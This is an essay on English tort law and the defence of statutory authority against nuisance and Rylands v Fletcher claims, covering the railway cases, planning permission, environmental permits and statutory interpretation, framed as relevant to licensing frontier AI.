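# Statutory authority as a defence to nuisance and Rylands v Fletcher claims, and its application to frontier AI licences

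## Nuisance, Rylands v Fletcher and the origin of the defence

Statutory authority is a defence to a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The defendant argues that an Act of Parliament made lawful what would otherwise have been a tort. English judges developed the defence in the nineteenth century, mostly in cases about steam railways, and courts across the Commonwealth still use it. It matters most for two torts that protect land: private nuisance and the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, which imposes strict liability, meaning that the claimant need not prove carelessness. When the defence succeeds, a neighbour who did nothing wrong bears a loss that the defendant would otherwise have had to pay for. Anyone who drafts a statute permitting a dangerous activity, such as running a railway or training the most capable AI models, may therefore be deciding, perhaps without realising it, who pays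 for the damage.

### Private nuisance

A person commits private nuisance by unduly interfering with someone else's use and enjoyment of land. Lord Reed and Lord Hodge restated the tort in the UK Supreme Court's *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd* (2024), a dispute over foul water that ran from public sewers into a canal. Typical examples are regular noise or smells, and sewage that keeps flowing into a stream on the claimant's land. The interference usually comes from land that the defendant controls. Because most nuisances continue over time, claimants commonly ask for an injunction ordering the defendant to stop, as well as damages for past harm.

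The word "unduly" means that people must tolerate the ordinary disturbances of living near others. Once interference exceeds that level, having taken care is no defence. Lord Hoffmann explained in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003) that if nobody can carry on an activity without unreasonable interference, nobody may carry it on at all, although the defendant pays damages only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. The tort protects interests in land, not the people on it. A householder whose walls shake can sue over the effect on the house, but someone injured by a falling brick must rely on another tort, usually negligence, which requires proof of carelessness.

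A defendant also does not escape liability by showing that the activity benefits the public, though a court may weigh that benefit when it chooses the remedy. The judge Baron Bramwell gave a reason for this in Bamford v Turnley (1862). He argued that railways had to be able to pay their expenses, and that these include the cost of a wood that an engine burns down. Wilde (2019), in *Railway Sparks*, has no doubt that Bramwell was thinking of a real fire, which had led to a case he judged a few years earlier. On Bramwell's view, a railway company that cannot avoid disturbing its neighbours cannot rely on its usefulness as a defence and must instead point to an Act of Parliament.

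### The rule in Rylands v Fletcher

Thomas Fletcher leased coal mines at the Red House Colliery in Lancashire. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a nearby mill and wanted more water for it, so in 1860 they had a reservoir built on a neighbour's land, with his permission. The report of the final appeal, the House of Lords' *John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks Plaintiffs in Error; and Thomas Fletcher Defendant*, describes the accident. While digging the bed, the contractors found five old vertical shafts, apparently choked with marl and rubbish. Nobody knew that the shafts led through abandoned workings to Fletcher's mine. The contractors did not take proper care to make the bed strong enough over them. On the morning of 11 December 1860, when the reservoir was only partly full, one shaft burst downwards and the water ran through the old workings into the colliery.

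Fletcher's claim was difficult because the mill owners had not been careless themselves. They had hired competent people and left the work to them. The Court of Exchequer decided against him in 1865, with Bramwell dissenting. The Exchequer Chamber, an appeal court, reversed that decision in 1866, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal in July 1868. Mr Justice Blackburn's judgment in the Exchequer Chamber set out the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*. A person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land and keeps there something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril", and is answerable for the damage that naturally follows if he does not. Blackburn compared the flooded mine with a crop eaten by a neighbour's cattle and a house made unhealthy by fumes from an alkali works. In each case, there would have been no damage if the neighbour had not brought the thing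 onto his land. In the Lords, Lord Cairns added that the defendant's use of the land had to be "non-natural".

The judges in Rylands v Fletcher feared the bursting of reservoirs. In March 1864, while the case was before the courts, the Bradfield Reservoir near Sheffield burst and killed about 250 people. Later courts nevertheless narrowed the rule, and two modern House of Lords decisions set its present limits.

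In Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather (1994), solvent from repeated small spillages at a tannery had seeped into the groundwater and polluted a water company's supply. Lord Goff held that a defendant may be liable for an escape that nobody could have foreseen, but only for damage of a foreseeable type. No one at the tannery could have foreseen this damage when the spillages happened, so the claim failed.

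Transco concerned a block of 66 flats in Stockport. In 1992 the council's water pipe to the block leaked unnoticed. The water soaked into an old railway embankment, which collapsed and left 27 metres of high-pressure gas main unsupported. Transco, which owned the main, spent £93,681 on repairs and sued the council without alleging negligence. Australia's highest court had merged the rule in Rylands v Fletcher into negligence. The Lords refused to do the same, but they restated the rule narrowly. The defendant must have brought or kept on the land something that he recognised, or ought to have recognised, as exceptionally dangerous if it escaped, however unlikely an escape was. His use of the land must be extraordinary for its time and place. The thing must escape onto land that someone else occupies, which is why a wartime munitions inspector lost her case over a shell that exploded inside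 the factory. The claimant can recover for damage to property interests, but not for death or personal injury. Transco lost because piping water to a block of flats was neither exceptionally dangerous nor an extraordinary use of land.

Lord Hoffmann doubted whether much of the rule was left. It does not cover damage caused by unusual natural events, by vandals, or by works that a statute authorises. Since Parliament tends to authorise the largest and riskiest works, he told the House of Lords, the rule "will usually have no application to really high risk activities". His example was the Bradfield Reservoir, the site of a disaster that helped to produce strict liability. Its builders had acted under statutory powers, so the people whose land it flooded would have had no remedy without proof of negligence.

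### The railway cases

The defence of statutory authority is older than the rule in Rylands v Fletcher. The Stockton and Darlington Railway, which opened in 1825, ran partly beside the Yarm turnpike, a toll road. Its first Act, passed in 1821, was for a horse-drawn line. The engineer George Stephenson then persuaded the lead promoter, Edward Pease, to try steam and change the route. The company went back to Parliament, and its solicitor, Francis Mewburn, added a clause about locomotives. Section 8 of the 1823 Act, which appears in UK Parliament's *A Collection of the Local and Personal Acts* (2021), made it lawful for the company to use "such and so many loco-motive or moveable Engines" as it thought proper. Section 6 withheld any power to damage existing houses and gardens without written consent, except those listed in a schedule. Section 8 contained no such condition to protect people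 on the road.

City, University of London's *All the Queen's Horses* (2018) retells how a hunting writer who called himself Nimrod met an engine beside the turnpike on a December evening in 1827, barely kept control of his horse, and described the machine as a "moving hell". Other horses bolted or overturned their carts. Prosecutors indicted the company's directors and enginemen for public nuisance, the offence of interfering with rights that belong to the public at large, such as safe passage along a highway. In R v Pease (1832) the Court of King's Bench found for the railway. Mr Justice Parke reasoned that no one can build and run a railway without causing some harm, that Parliament must have known this when it granted the power, and that it must have judged the railway worth the loss to local people. He read section 8 as placing no conditions on how the company used its engines. The company's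 counsel had argued more cautiously, stressing that it ran engines of the best construction so as to cause the least inconvenience.

After Pease, a prosecution over frightened horses, the defence came into conflict with strict liability in Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway, a private claim over a fire. Sparks from a locomotive in South Wales had destroyed eight acres of woodland. The company had paid the landowner for some of the earlier fires, but it contested this claim, and the court accepted that it had done everything practicable to make the engine safe. The landowner's counsel compared a steam engine to a tiger, whose keeper is liable for any harm it does. Bramwell agreed in substance, and said Parliament could never have meant to give the company a right to throw lighted coals onto neighbouring land.

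The Exchequer Chamber reversed him in 1860. Chief Justice Cockburn accepted that someone who keeps a dangerous instrument may be liable without negligence. But he held that a defendant is not responsible for damage that results without negligence if the legislature has authorised the use of a particular thing, and the defendant uses it for the authorised purpose and takes every precaution against injury. According to the headnote of *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company*, those precautions must include every means that science can suggest. Owners of burnt crops could still sue for negligence, and many did, but they lost the easier claim in which the company's care would have made no difference.

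Section 86 of the Railways Clauses Consolidation Act 1845, a standard clause for railway Acts, made it lawful for a company to use locomotives. In *Hammersmith and City Railway Co v Brand* (1869), trains on a new line shook a house and exposed it to smoke and noise, and its value fell, though the company had taken none of the owner's land. *All the queen's horses* (Wilde, 2017) explains that the House of Lords held that section 86 ruled out liability in nuisance, provided that the company could not run locomotives at all without causing the vibration. The Lords also refused the owner statutory compensation, because they read the compensation provisions as covering damage from the construction of a railway but not from its use. Lord Colonsay thought that Parliament would have mentioned the effects of running trains if it had meant to provide compensation for them. Lord Cairns dissented. The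 decision established that Parliament can authorise a harm without providing compensation for the person who suffers it.

Jones v Festiniog Railway (1868) isolates the effect of statutory authority better than the other cases here. The machine, the accident and the standard of care were much the same as in Vaughan, but the Festiniog company's Act had no clause authorising locomotives. The Act dated from 1832, when horses and stationary winding engines were to move the wagons, and the company later brought in steam locomotives without going back to Parliament for a new power. Sparks set fire to a haystack and burned down a barn. The company had taken all reasonable precautions, but it lost. Blackburn applied his own rule from Rylands. Mr Justice Lush, in the extract in *Jones v Festiniog Railway*, found nothing in the Act that licensed locomotives, so the company used a highly dangerous machine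 at its own peril.

### Why an authorised act is not a wrong

At its simplest, the defence is that an act authorised by statute is lawful, so there is no wrong to sue on. The UK Supreme Court put it in nearly those terms in 2024, adding that bodies with statutory powers are otherwise liable in tort like anyone else. The defendant is denying that there was a tort, not admitting one and asking to be excused. The defence does not cover carelessness, because judges do not suppose that Parliament ever authorised anyone to use a power carelessly.

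The cases give two justifications for the defence, one stronger than the other. Parke's was that Parliament had already weighed the losses against the benefits, which is doubtful as history. Parliament passed section 8 two years before the line opened, and its members can hardly have foreseen what happened on the Yarm road. The record on fires is fuller but mixed. In 1836 a House of Lords committee heard from the leading engineers, learned that the wire guards then available for chimneys choked the draught, and recommended that companies pay for fire damage through a cheap and quick procedure. Parliament did not enact the proposal. The economist Ronald Coase later treated the railways' immunity as the product of government action. The legal historian Brian Simpson replied that judges had made the defence and that Parliament's silence did not amount to approval. Wilde agrees that judges made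 it, but finds in the parliamentary debates that railway interests knew the common law suited them and that Parliament may have deliberately left it largely alone.

The other justification is parliamentary sovereignty, because a court that forbade trains Parliament had permitted would be overruling Parliament. This argument is much stronger, but it only explains why a court should not stop the trains, not why the company should not pay for the wood, since a company can run trains and pay for fires as well. Bramwell made this objection and never gave it up. In 1880, in a case about a traction engine on a public road, he said again that Pease and Vaughan were wrong. The majority gave the formal answer that damages are a remedy for wrongs and an authorised act is not a wrong, so any payment has to come from the statute. Blackburn, who framed strict liability in Rylands and had sat in Vaughan,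 readily accepted this. He advised the Lords in Brand that damage from authorised operations goes uncompensated, in the absence of negligence, unless the statute expressly provides otherwise.

### The questions in order

The cases leave a lawyer with a series of questions, best taken in this order.

1. Does the document authorise the activity, or only regulate it? An Act that empowers a company to run locomotives authorises them. A regulatory permit, such as planning permission, lifts a public-law prohibition and may leave the neighbours' rights where they were.
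2. What do its words cover? The Festiniog company had authority to run a railway, but not to run it by steam.
3. Has Parliament excluded the claim in some other way? A statutory scheme can remove a right to sue without authorising the harm.
4. Was the harm inevitable? The defence does not reach a nuisance that the defendant could feasibly have avoided.
5. Was it a sudden escape? Burst mains and gas explosions raise the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, and a separate line of cases protects some statutory undertakers, the bodies that supply such services under statutory powers or duties.
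6. Does a statute provide expressly for who pays? The owner of the house in Brand could point to a compensation provision, but it stopped at the building of the line.

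## Does the document authorise the activity or only regulate it?

A defendant in a nuisance claim may rely on a private Act passed for its own project, a general Act that gives powers to public bodies, an order or licence made under an Act, a planning permission or an environmental permit. All five allow the activity in some sense, but they do not all take away a neighbour's right to sue. Lord Neuberger explained the difference in the UK Supreme Court's *Coventry and others (Respondents) v Lawrence and another (Appellants)* (2014), a case about a speedway stadium (also known as Lawrence v Fen Tigers). He said that planning permission only removes a bar that planning law imposes in the public interest, and does not make a development lawful. Landowners in the nineteenth century needed no such permission, and their neighbours could still sue them.

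| Document | Who decides | Neighbours' interests | Effect on a nuisance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Act for a named project | Parliament | Courts presume that Parliament weighed them | Bars a claim for harm that was inevitable |
| General Act conferring powers | Parliament grants the power; a public body usually picks the site | Parliament may never have considered these neighbours | Bars a claim only if the Act allows a nuisance, expressly or by necessary implication |
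| Order or licence made under an Act | A minister or agency | Depends on the procedure | Bars a claim only if the Act lets the decision-maker authorise the interference |
| Planning permission | A local council, or a minister | One factor among many | No defence, but may be evidence or affect the remedy |
| Environmental permit | A regulator | Protected mainly by limits on emissions | No defence, but may be evidence |

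Private Acts are the easiest to classify. The railway companies got their powers this way, as did the oil company in Allen v Gulf Oil (1981), the leading modern case on inevitable harm. General Acts are harder, because Parliament may want a service without having decided where it should be located. The Metropolitan Poor Act 1867 required a London authority to provide hospitals for the sick poor, and the authority built one for smallpox patients. In Metropolitan Asylum District v Hill (1881) the House of Lords held that the hospital was a nuisance and that the Act was no defence, since nothing in it suggested that the authority could use its powers in ways that harmed its neighbours. Lord Blackburn accepted that suitable sites would be hard to find, but said that this was a problem for the legislature.

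### Planning permission

Most of the argument since 1990 has been about planning permission. Courts judge noise and smells partly by the character of the neighbourhood, so people in an industrial district must put up with more than people in a quiet one. A defendant can therefore concede that a council has no power to license a nuisance, and still argue that the council's planning permission changed the neighbourhood so much that the noise is no longer a nuisance.

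That argument succeeded in Gillingham v Medway Dock. In 1983 Gillingham council gave permission for a commercial port in part of the old naval dockyard at Chatham. The port was to run round the clock, and lorries could reach it only along two residential roads. The council knew this would disturb residents, as the summary in *Gillingham BC v Medway (Chatham) Dock Co Ltd and others* (1992) notes, but thought the economic benefits were worth it. Some years later it changed its priorities and sued the dock company in public nuisance to keep heavy lorries off the roads at night. It could have modified the permission instead, but would have had to pay compensation.

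Mr Justice Buckley dismissed the claim in July 1991. He reasoned that Parliament had given planning authorities the task of balancing the community's interests against those of individuals, under a procedure with rights to object, public inquiries and judicial review. Once a council had permitted a development, a court should treat that development as part of the neighbourhood when deciding whether there was a nuisance. The dock company was running a normal commercial port, so on that test the lorries were part of the neighbourhood. Buckley accepted that planning permission is not a licence to commit a nuisance, but the effect on residents of the two roads was much the same as if it were.

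In Wheeler v Saunders, three years later, the Court of Appeal refused to extend his approach. The company behind a pig farm beside Dr Wheeler's house had obtained planning permission for two new buildings, which held up to 800 pigs above channels of slurry. One stood 11 metres from a holiday cottage that Wheeler and his wife let to visitors, although an expert told the trial judge that the government did not encourage such buildings within 100 metres of a house. Some guests left early because of the smell, noise and insects. The court upheld an injunction and £1,500 in damages for the smell, according to the Estates Gazette report, *Wheeler and another v JJ Saunders Ltd and others*.

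Wheeler is useful because the judges agreed that the smell was inevitable once pigs occupied the buildings. Lord Justice Staughton said that the company would have been immune if a statute had authorised the buildings. It lost because it had only planning permission. He explained that Parliament is sovereign and can abolish civil rights, whereas a planning authority has only the powers that Parliament has delegated to it, and he did not find it self-evident that these included abolishing civil rights. Lord Justice Peter Gibson added that objectors cannot appeal against a grant of permission, and that courts should be slow to let such decisions destroy private rights without compensation. Sir John May said that if planning permission could license a nuisance, it could also license a trespass. Yet even with planning permission, a developer who wants to run electric cables across someone else's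 land must obtain a wayleave, a separate right to put them there.

The court did not overrule Gillingham. Staughton distinguished it because the pig houses covered only about 350 square metres and the permission for them was not "a strategic planning decision affected by considerations of public interest". The council had also not weighed the neighbours' interests well. The company's letter had described the new buildings as replacements for old ones, and the planners had not consulted the council's own environmental health department. For the next twenty years, defendants with larger projects could argue that their permissions were strategic planning decisions.

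The Supreme Court rejected most of that argument in Lawrence. The stadium, in rural Suffolk, had planning permission for speedway from 1975 and later added stock car racing. A motocross track behind it had permission from 1992. Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields bought a bungalow about 560 metres from the stadium in January 2006 and complained about the noise within three months. The trial judge found a nuisance and set noise limits by injunction. The Court of Appeal reversed him because it regarded the racing as an established part of the locality.

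In restoring the injunction, Lord Neuberger objected that a claimant could hardly ever win on the Court of Appeal's approach, because noise that is treated as part of a neighbourhood's character can scarcely be too loud for that neighbourhood. A court should therefore count the defendant's activity as part of the locality only to the extent that it is not a nuisance. He also rejected a special rule for strategic permissions, because nobody could say with confidence which permissions were strategic, and the rule would make it harder to sue the more disruptive the development was. Planners have to consider the neighbours, but they also weigh political and economic factors that are irrelevant to a nuisance claim, and they may assume that a neighbour with a good claim can still bring it.

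Lord Neuberger concluded that much of Buckley J's reasoning could not stand, though the council may have deserved to lose for other reasons. Lord Carnwath would have kept an exception, which no other judge adopted, for rare decisions like the one at Chatham, in which an authority deliberately changes the pattern of land use in an area.

### Evidence and remedy

A planning permission can still help a defendant in two ways. The first is as evidence. If planners have considered noise carefully and decided it is acceptable after 8.30 in the morning, or below a certain decibel level, a judge may take that as a starting point. Carnwath would make a defendant who relies on such limits prove that it kept to them, and he thought a breach would strengthen the claimant's case. The permission for the Suffolk stadium was little help because it limited days and hours but set no noise level. A better example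 is Watson v Croft Promosport (2009), about a motor racing circuit whose owner had agreed with the planning authority to sort its activities into five noise bands. The courts found a nuisance despite the agreement, but they used some of its noise criteria to decide how much racing the neighbours had to accept.

Planning permission can also affect the remedy. A judge who has found a nuisance may award damages instead of an injunction, though for most of the twentieth century judges did this only exceptionally. In Lawrence the UK Supreme Court told them to be more flexible, and said that planning permission can count in favour of damages, especially if the council was fairly influenced by the public benefit and the activity cannot go on without the nuisance. The judges disagreed about how far to take this. Lord Sumption suggested that perhaps courts should not, as a matter of principle, grant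 an injunction against a use that needs planning permission and has it. Lord Mance replied that most people value an undisturbed home for reasons that have little to do with money, and both he and Lord Carnwath rejected any presumption against an injunction.

A claimant who gets damages instead of an injunction is still much better off than one who loses to a defence of statutory authority. Damages also meet much of Buckley's concern about letting private claims defeat a scheme that planners have approved, because the port can keep working and pay the people it disturbs. Carnwath quoted the legal scholar Maria Lee's observation that the public interest in a project going ahead does not settle who should bear its costs. Bramwell had made much the same point about woods burnt by railways.

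### Environmental permits and the argument from compliance

Environmental permits give a defendant a more attractive argument. They often contain detailed conditions that a specialist agency enforces, so the defendant can argue that it should not be liable if it did everything the agency required.

Biffa, a waste company, made this argument about a landfill site at Ware in Hertfordshire, which had held an Environment Agency permit since 2003. The site was one of the first in the country to take "pre-treated" waste. Transfer stations had already removed anything recyclable, so the remaining waste was more organic and had had longer to rot. Tipping began in July 2004, and residents of a nearby housing estate began complaining within a week. The smell came and went for five years. The trial judge, Mr Justice Coulson, dismissed the residents' claims. In the appeal, *Barr & Ors v Biffa Waste Services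 Ltd* (2012), 152 households claimed in nuisance alone. They had dropped their allegations of negligence and did not rely on any breach of the permit.

Coulson relied on the defences that legislation gives waste operators. Tipping waste without a permit is a crime, but an operator that follows its permit has a complete defence. A council can also take action over smells as a "statutory nuisance", but the operator may defend itself by showing that it used the best practicable means to prevent them. Coulson saw no reason why liability to neighbours should have different limits. It made little sense to him for detailed rules to permit an activity while the general principles of the common law made the operator liable for it. He concluded that the common law should be consistent with the legislation, and that using land as the permit allowed was reasonable use.

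The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. The argument has some force, because operators need to know in advance what they may do and judges are not well placed to redo a regulator's work, but the court's reasons are stronger. Lord Justice Carnwath first noted that a best-practicable-means defence to statutory nuisance had existed since at least 1875, and nobody had suggested that it also applied to private claims. He said there was no principle that the common law should "march with" a statutory scheme on a similar subject. Such a scheme gave no ground for cutting down private rights unless statute expressly or impliedly authorised the nuisance.

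The permit prohibited odours likely to cause pollution, harm to health or "serious detriment to the amenity of the locality". Coulson had inferred that it allowed less serious odours. Carnwath thought this reversed the condition's purpose, which was to give the agency an extra control that it could enforce easily. He could not see how a rule requiring an operator to prevent or reduce emissions could authorise them.

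Biffa also wanted the court to respect a judgment that nobody had made. The original working plan did not deal with the smell of pre-treated waste, and Biffa prepared an odour management plan only in December 2004, after months of complaints. Apparently nobody had consulted the residents about the permit's terms. Even if compliance were relevant, Biffa would have had to prove it, and magistrates had already convicted it on four charges of breaching the odour condition. *Odour to joy*, by the claimants' barristers Tromans and Dobson, summarises the result as a simple rule that it is no defence that the operator followed its permit and was not negligent.

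Biffa also argued that European law obliged the United Kingdom to provide a network of waste sites, and that its landfill helped meet that duty. Carnwath compared this to the smallpox hospital case, where the builders had a duty of their own and still lost. Biffa's position was weaker, since no statute required it to run a landfill.

Coulson's best example was a permit that requires the operator to repair its gas system, where the repairs themselves release a smell. Carnwath agreed that it would be illogical to hold the operator liable for doing what the permit obliged it to do, but he thought the ordinary law of nuisance already allows for necessary temporary works. He did not have to decide what would happen if a permit required something that caused a lasting nuisance.

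In Lawrence, Carnwath wrote that his statement in Barr was accurate as history but too simple as a guide to how the law should develop. But Neuberger adopted the statement in the same case for planning permission, and in 2024 the UK Supreme Court quoted it again and said that courts have never treated statutory controls over pollution as a reason to reduce rights in private nuisance.

### When a delegated consent carries statutory authority

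Parliament can let a minister or an agency authorise an interference with private rights, provided that the Act under which the consent is made gives that power expressly or by necessary implication. The Planning Act 2008 goes further and attaches immunity from nuisance claims directly to development consent orders for major infrastructure, unless the order provides otherwise. Courts in British Columbia have also accepted the defence for the Kenney Dam, which operated under government water licences.

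A lawyer should therefore read the parent Act before the licence. The Act shows whether the decision-maker can authorise harm to neighbours or can only release the applicant from a prohibition. If it can only do the latter, no wording in the licence can supply the defence. If it has the wider power, the licence will show whether it used that power, for which activity and on what conditions. Ordinary planning permission does not supply the defence, because nothing in the planning Acts suggests that a council may take away a neighbour's claim. Even if the parent Act had given the wider power, Biffa's permit would not have supplied the defence, since it did not purport to authorise the smell.

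### Signs of a grant of authority

Where the parent Act is unclear, Sir John May's comparison with trespass offers a practical test. A statute is more likely to authorise a nuisance if it lets the consent holder interfere with other people's land than if it only lets the holder use its own. The nineteenth-century railway Acts, for example, gave companies power to acquire or interfere with other people's property, as well as protection from nuisance claims.

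A court can more readily infer that Parliament accepted a project's effects on the people nearby if Parliament itself named the project and its site. The inference is weak if the applicant chose both and an official checked the proposal against general standards. Conditions that tell the operator to prevent or reduce emissions are also evidence that the document only regulates the activity.

Other signs are less reliable. Operating without the document may be an offence, which suggests that the document only lifts a prohibition, but major infrastructure also needs official approval and the 2008 Act still protects it. A duty to provide a service helps the defendant somewhat, though it was not enough in the smallpox hospital case. A compensation scheme for neighbours suggests that Parliament expected them to lose their claims. The lack of a scheme suggests the opposite, but the UK Supreme Court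 calls this important rather than conclusive, and the claim in Brand failed even though no compensation was available.

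## Reading the statute: express words, implication and limits

After finding a document that can authorise harm to neighbours, a lawyer has to work out which harm it authorised. Viscount Sumner treated this as the first question in *Manchester Corporation v Farnworth* (1930), a case about fumes from a power station. Statutes seldom specify the harm directly. An Act for sewers or hospitals usually deals at length with money, land and officials but leaves out the neighbours' right to sue, so judges have had to develop rules for interpreting the omission.

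### The presumption that private rights survive

Courts start by presuming that the neighbours keep their rights. In Metropolitan Asylum District v Hill, Lord Blackburn said that anyone who claims that the legislature meant to take away private rights must show it "by express words, or by necessary implication". He had earlier advised in Brand that authorised harm goes uncompensated unless the statute provides otherwise. The two opinions are consistent, because Hill sets a strict test for finding authority and the rule in Brand applies only once a court has found it.

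Modern courts connect the presumption to the principle of legality, which protects fundamental rights generally. Lord Reed and Lord Hodge (2024), in *Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd (No 2)*, identified two such rights in these cases, the peaceful enjoyment of property and access to a court when someone threatens that enjoyment. They relied on Lord Hoffmann's statement in *Simms*, a case about prisoners seeking interviews with journalists, that fundamental rights "cannot be overridden by general or ambiguous words". They added that the need for express language or necessary implication is a high hurdle.

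The formula is much the same as Blackburn's, but Hoffmann gave a better reason for it, which was that the full effect of general words was too likely to pass unnoticed in the democratic process. In the older cases, judges said they were discovering what Parliament intended. Linden (1962), in *Legislative authority as a defense to tort liability*, called that a myth. He argued that legislatures seldom, if ever, think about civil liability when they authorise an activity, and that even if they debated it, the members would hardly end up sharing a single intention. In his view, judges used the search for intention, along with narrow points about where and how the defendant did the work, to escape a rule they no longer liked.

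Linden is probably right about the history, at least for the Stockton and Darlington Act. But the principle of legality applies whether or not Parliament had a view. If Parliament never considered the neighbours, that is a reason to preserve their claims, and anyone who wants those claims removed must persuade Parliament to deal with them openly.

This differs considerably from R v Pease, where Mr Justice Parke reasoned from the fact that section 8 contained no conditions. A modern judge could not rely on the breadth of the words alone. The railway might still win, but on the ground that the harm was unavoidable, since nobody could run a steam engine beside a turnpike without horses seeing it.

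### What makes an implication necessary

Few statutes expressly permit a nuisance, so defendants usually argue that the statute permits it by implication. Probe International's *The Defence of Statutory Authority* traces this argument to a Latin maxim that someone who grants a thing also grants "that without which the grant would be worthless". If applied loosely, the maxim would justify almost anything a company found useful.

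The modern standard is stricter. In *Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd and another v United Utilities Water Plc* (2014), the earlier of two Supreme Court cases between the canal company and its local sewerage company, Lord Sumption said that an implied right to commit a tort must be necessary, not just convenient or reasonable. Generally, this means that the right is necessarily implicit in the statute's express terms or that the statute's purpose cannot be effectually achieved without it. In particular, a court may imply the right if nobody could exercise a statutory power, or perform a statutory duty, without doing the act complained of.

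British Waterways Board v Severn Trent Water (2001) shows how hard it is to establish an implied statutory power. Section 159 of the Water Industry Act 1991 gave sewerage companies an express power to lay pipes through private land. Severn Trent claimed that this implied a power to discharge surface water from its pipes into a canal without the owner's consent. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because, although a sewer must empty somewhere, it did not have to empty into the canal. The company could discharge into rivers or the sea, onto its own land, or onto someone else's land by agreement, and if the owner refused or asked too much, it could buy the right compulsorily. Lord Justice Chadwick said the argument rested on the premise that Parliament must have meant sewerage companies to discharge onto other people's property without paying. He left open whether one could assume that for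 a public authority working for public health, but he would not assume it for a privatised industry.

Whether the defence succeeds depends heavily on how the court describes what Parliament authorised. Neighbours can object that a hospital should have been built elsewhere if the Act authorises hospitals in general, but not if it authorises a hospital on that particular field. Much of the case law is about how to identify the right description.

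### A named site or a free choice

In *Hill*, the Act authorised hospitals in general, but Parliament had not chosen Hampstead as a site. According to ICLR's *Hill v The Managers of The Metropolitan Asylum District*, a summary of the case at an earlier stage, the asylum was set up under an order of the Local Government Board, a government department. The Board's order did not turn a general power into a decision by Parliament that the people of Hampstead should live beside smallpox patients.

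The House of Lords decided *Metropolitan Asylum District Managers v Hill* on 7 March 1881. Hansard records that by 23 May the managers had asked the government for legislation to define and enlarge their powers, which is what the presumption is meant to make a public body do. The ruling concerned the defence and did not settle whether the hospital was a nuisance. Hansard's *Public Health Metropolitan Asylums Board* quotes a later judgment in which the Lord Chancellor called for a new trial because the jury had based its verdict on unsatisfactory evidence.

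The House of Lords reached the opposite result in London, Brighton and South Coast Railway v Truman (1885). The railway company's Act allowed it to buy extra land by agreement, in places it thought suitable, for yards to hold the cattle it carried. It opened a yard beside its Croydon station, and the neighbours complained about the noise. Parliament had not chosen this site, just as it had not chosen the one in Hampstead, but the Lords refused an injunction and did not require the company to look for a site that would disturb fewer people.

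The decisions in Truman and Hill are better explained by how much Parliament had settled than by who picked the site. In Truman, Parliament had fixed the route of the railway, and a railway that carries cattle has to load and unload them near the line. The Act also mentioned cattle yards expressly. In Hill, nothing tied the hospital to any part of London, and the managers could not show that every possible site would have harmed somebody.

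The Lord Chancellor relied on *Truman* twenty years later in *Mayor and Corporation of Westminster v London and North-Western Railway Co* (1905). Westminster's council had power to build lavatories under its streets but no power to build subways. It built a lavatory with entrances on both sides of a road, and people used it to cross. The Lords held that the council had not exceeded its powers, since it had honestly set out to build a lavatory. The Lord Chancellor said that where the legislature leaves a choice to a particular body, no court can contest how the body uses it, provided that the body does what the legislature authorised (judgment as printed on the case-law site judy.legal).

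The tram company failed to meet that condition in *Rapier v London Tramways Co* (1893). Its Act authorised two lines, laid according to deposited plans, together with the "works and conveniences connected therewith". The company built large blocks of stables near the plaintiff's house, and he sued over the smell. The company needed stables because its trams were horse-drawn, but the Act did not mention them and gave no compulsory power to take land for them. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision against the company. The general phrase about connected works did not protect it in the way that the express mention of cattle yards had protected the defendant in *Truman*.

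A promoter who wants protection should therefore have Parliament identify the project as closely as possible. The Act for the HS2 railway does this by incorporating the deposited plans. But Wilde argues that the line may still cause losses that were not inevitable, which the defence would not cover.

### Power or duty

A statute may permit a body to act ("may") or require it to ("shall"). In Hill, Lord Watson thought that where a statute leaves a body to decide whether to use a general power at all, the fair inference is that Parliament meant it to respect private rights when using that power. If the body cannot build the hospital without harming the neighbours, it can decide not to build it. A body under a duty has no such choice, so a court may find it easier to accept that Parliament authorised the consequences.

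Whether a statute gives a power or imposes a duty depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of its words. In Julius v Bishop of Oxford (1880), excerpted on judy.legal, the House of Lords treated the phrase "it shall be lawful" as naturally giving a power, and required anyone alleging a duty to point to something in the circumstances that created it.

The distinction is a weak guide to nuisance, though. The railway Acts used the same permissive phrase. No one forced the Stockton and Darlington company to run locomotives, or the Hammersmith company to run trains past Mrs Brand's house, yet both successfully relied on their Acts. They succeeded because Parliament had identified the activity closely enough for a court to see that it entailed the harm.

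A duty can also be too general to provide a defence. Under the Public Health Act 1875, local authorities had to drain their districts and householders had a right to connect their drains to the public sewers, but this left open what the authorities should do with the sewage. In Jones v Llanrwst Urban District Council (1911), the council argued that it could not refuse the sewage and so should not be liable for discharging it into the river Conway. Mr Justice Parker compared the council to a cesspit owner who has given someone else the right to use the cesspit, which is no excuse for letting the contents out onto a neighbour's land. He granted an injunction but suspended it for 18 months so that the council could carry out works.

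### Compensation

Compensation clauses are better evidence, because they show whether Parliament thought about the people who would lose. A clause that provides for compensation shows that the Act authorises some harm, but the claimant's harm may still fall outside it, as it did in R v Darlington Local Board of Health (1864). The board had diverted water from a stream into its sewers, and a miller downstream could no longer run his mill properly. He claimed compensation under the statute and lost. The board had needed the written consent of people with rights in the stream and had not obtained his, so its act was unauthorised and he should have sued in tort. Mr Justice Blackburn explained that statutory compensation replaces the claim that authorisation takes away, so none is payable for an unauthorised act.

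The Court of Appeal set out how compensation fits with the other indicators in Price's Patent Candle Co v London County Council (1908). In heavy rain one of the council's pumping stations relieved an overloaded sewer by discharging storm water, mixed with sewage, into a watercourse that belonged to the candle company. The council argued that it could be liable only if it had been negligent. The court disagreed and upheld an injunction. Sir Herbert Cozens-Hardy, the Master of the Rolls, gave three propositions, which Lord Reed and Lord Hodge later called a helpful summary:

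1. A court presumes that a public body has no authority to create a nuisance, or otherwise to affect private rights, unless the statute provides compensation.
2. The presumption gives way if the statute's language is clear enough to authorise the nuisance without compensation.
3. If the statute confers a power but adds that the body must not create a nuisance, it is no defence that nobody could do the work without creating one.

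Under the first two propositions, compensation is a factor to be weighed. In Brand, for example, the presumption was rebutted. But no amount of contrary evidence can overcome the third proposition.

### Nuisance clauses

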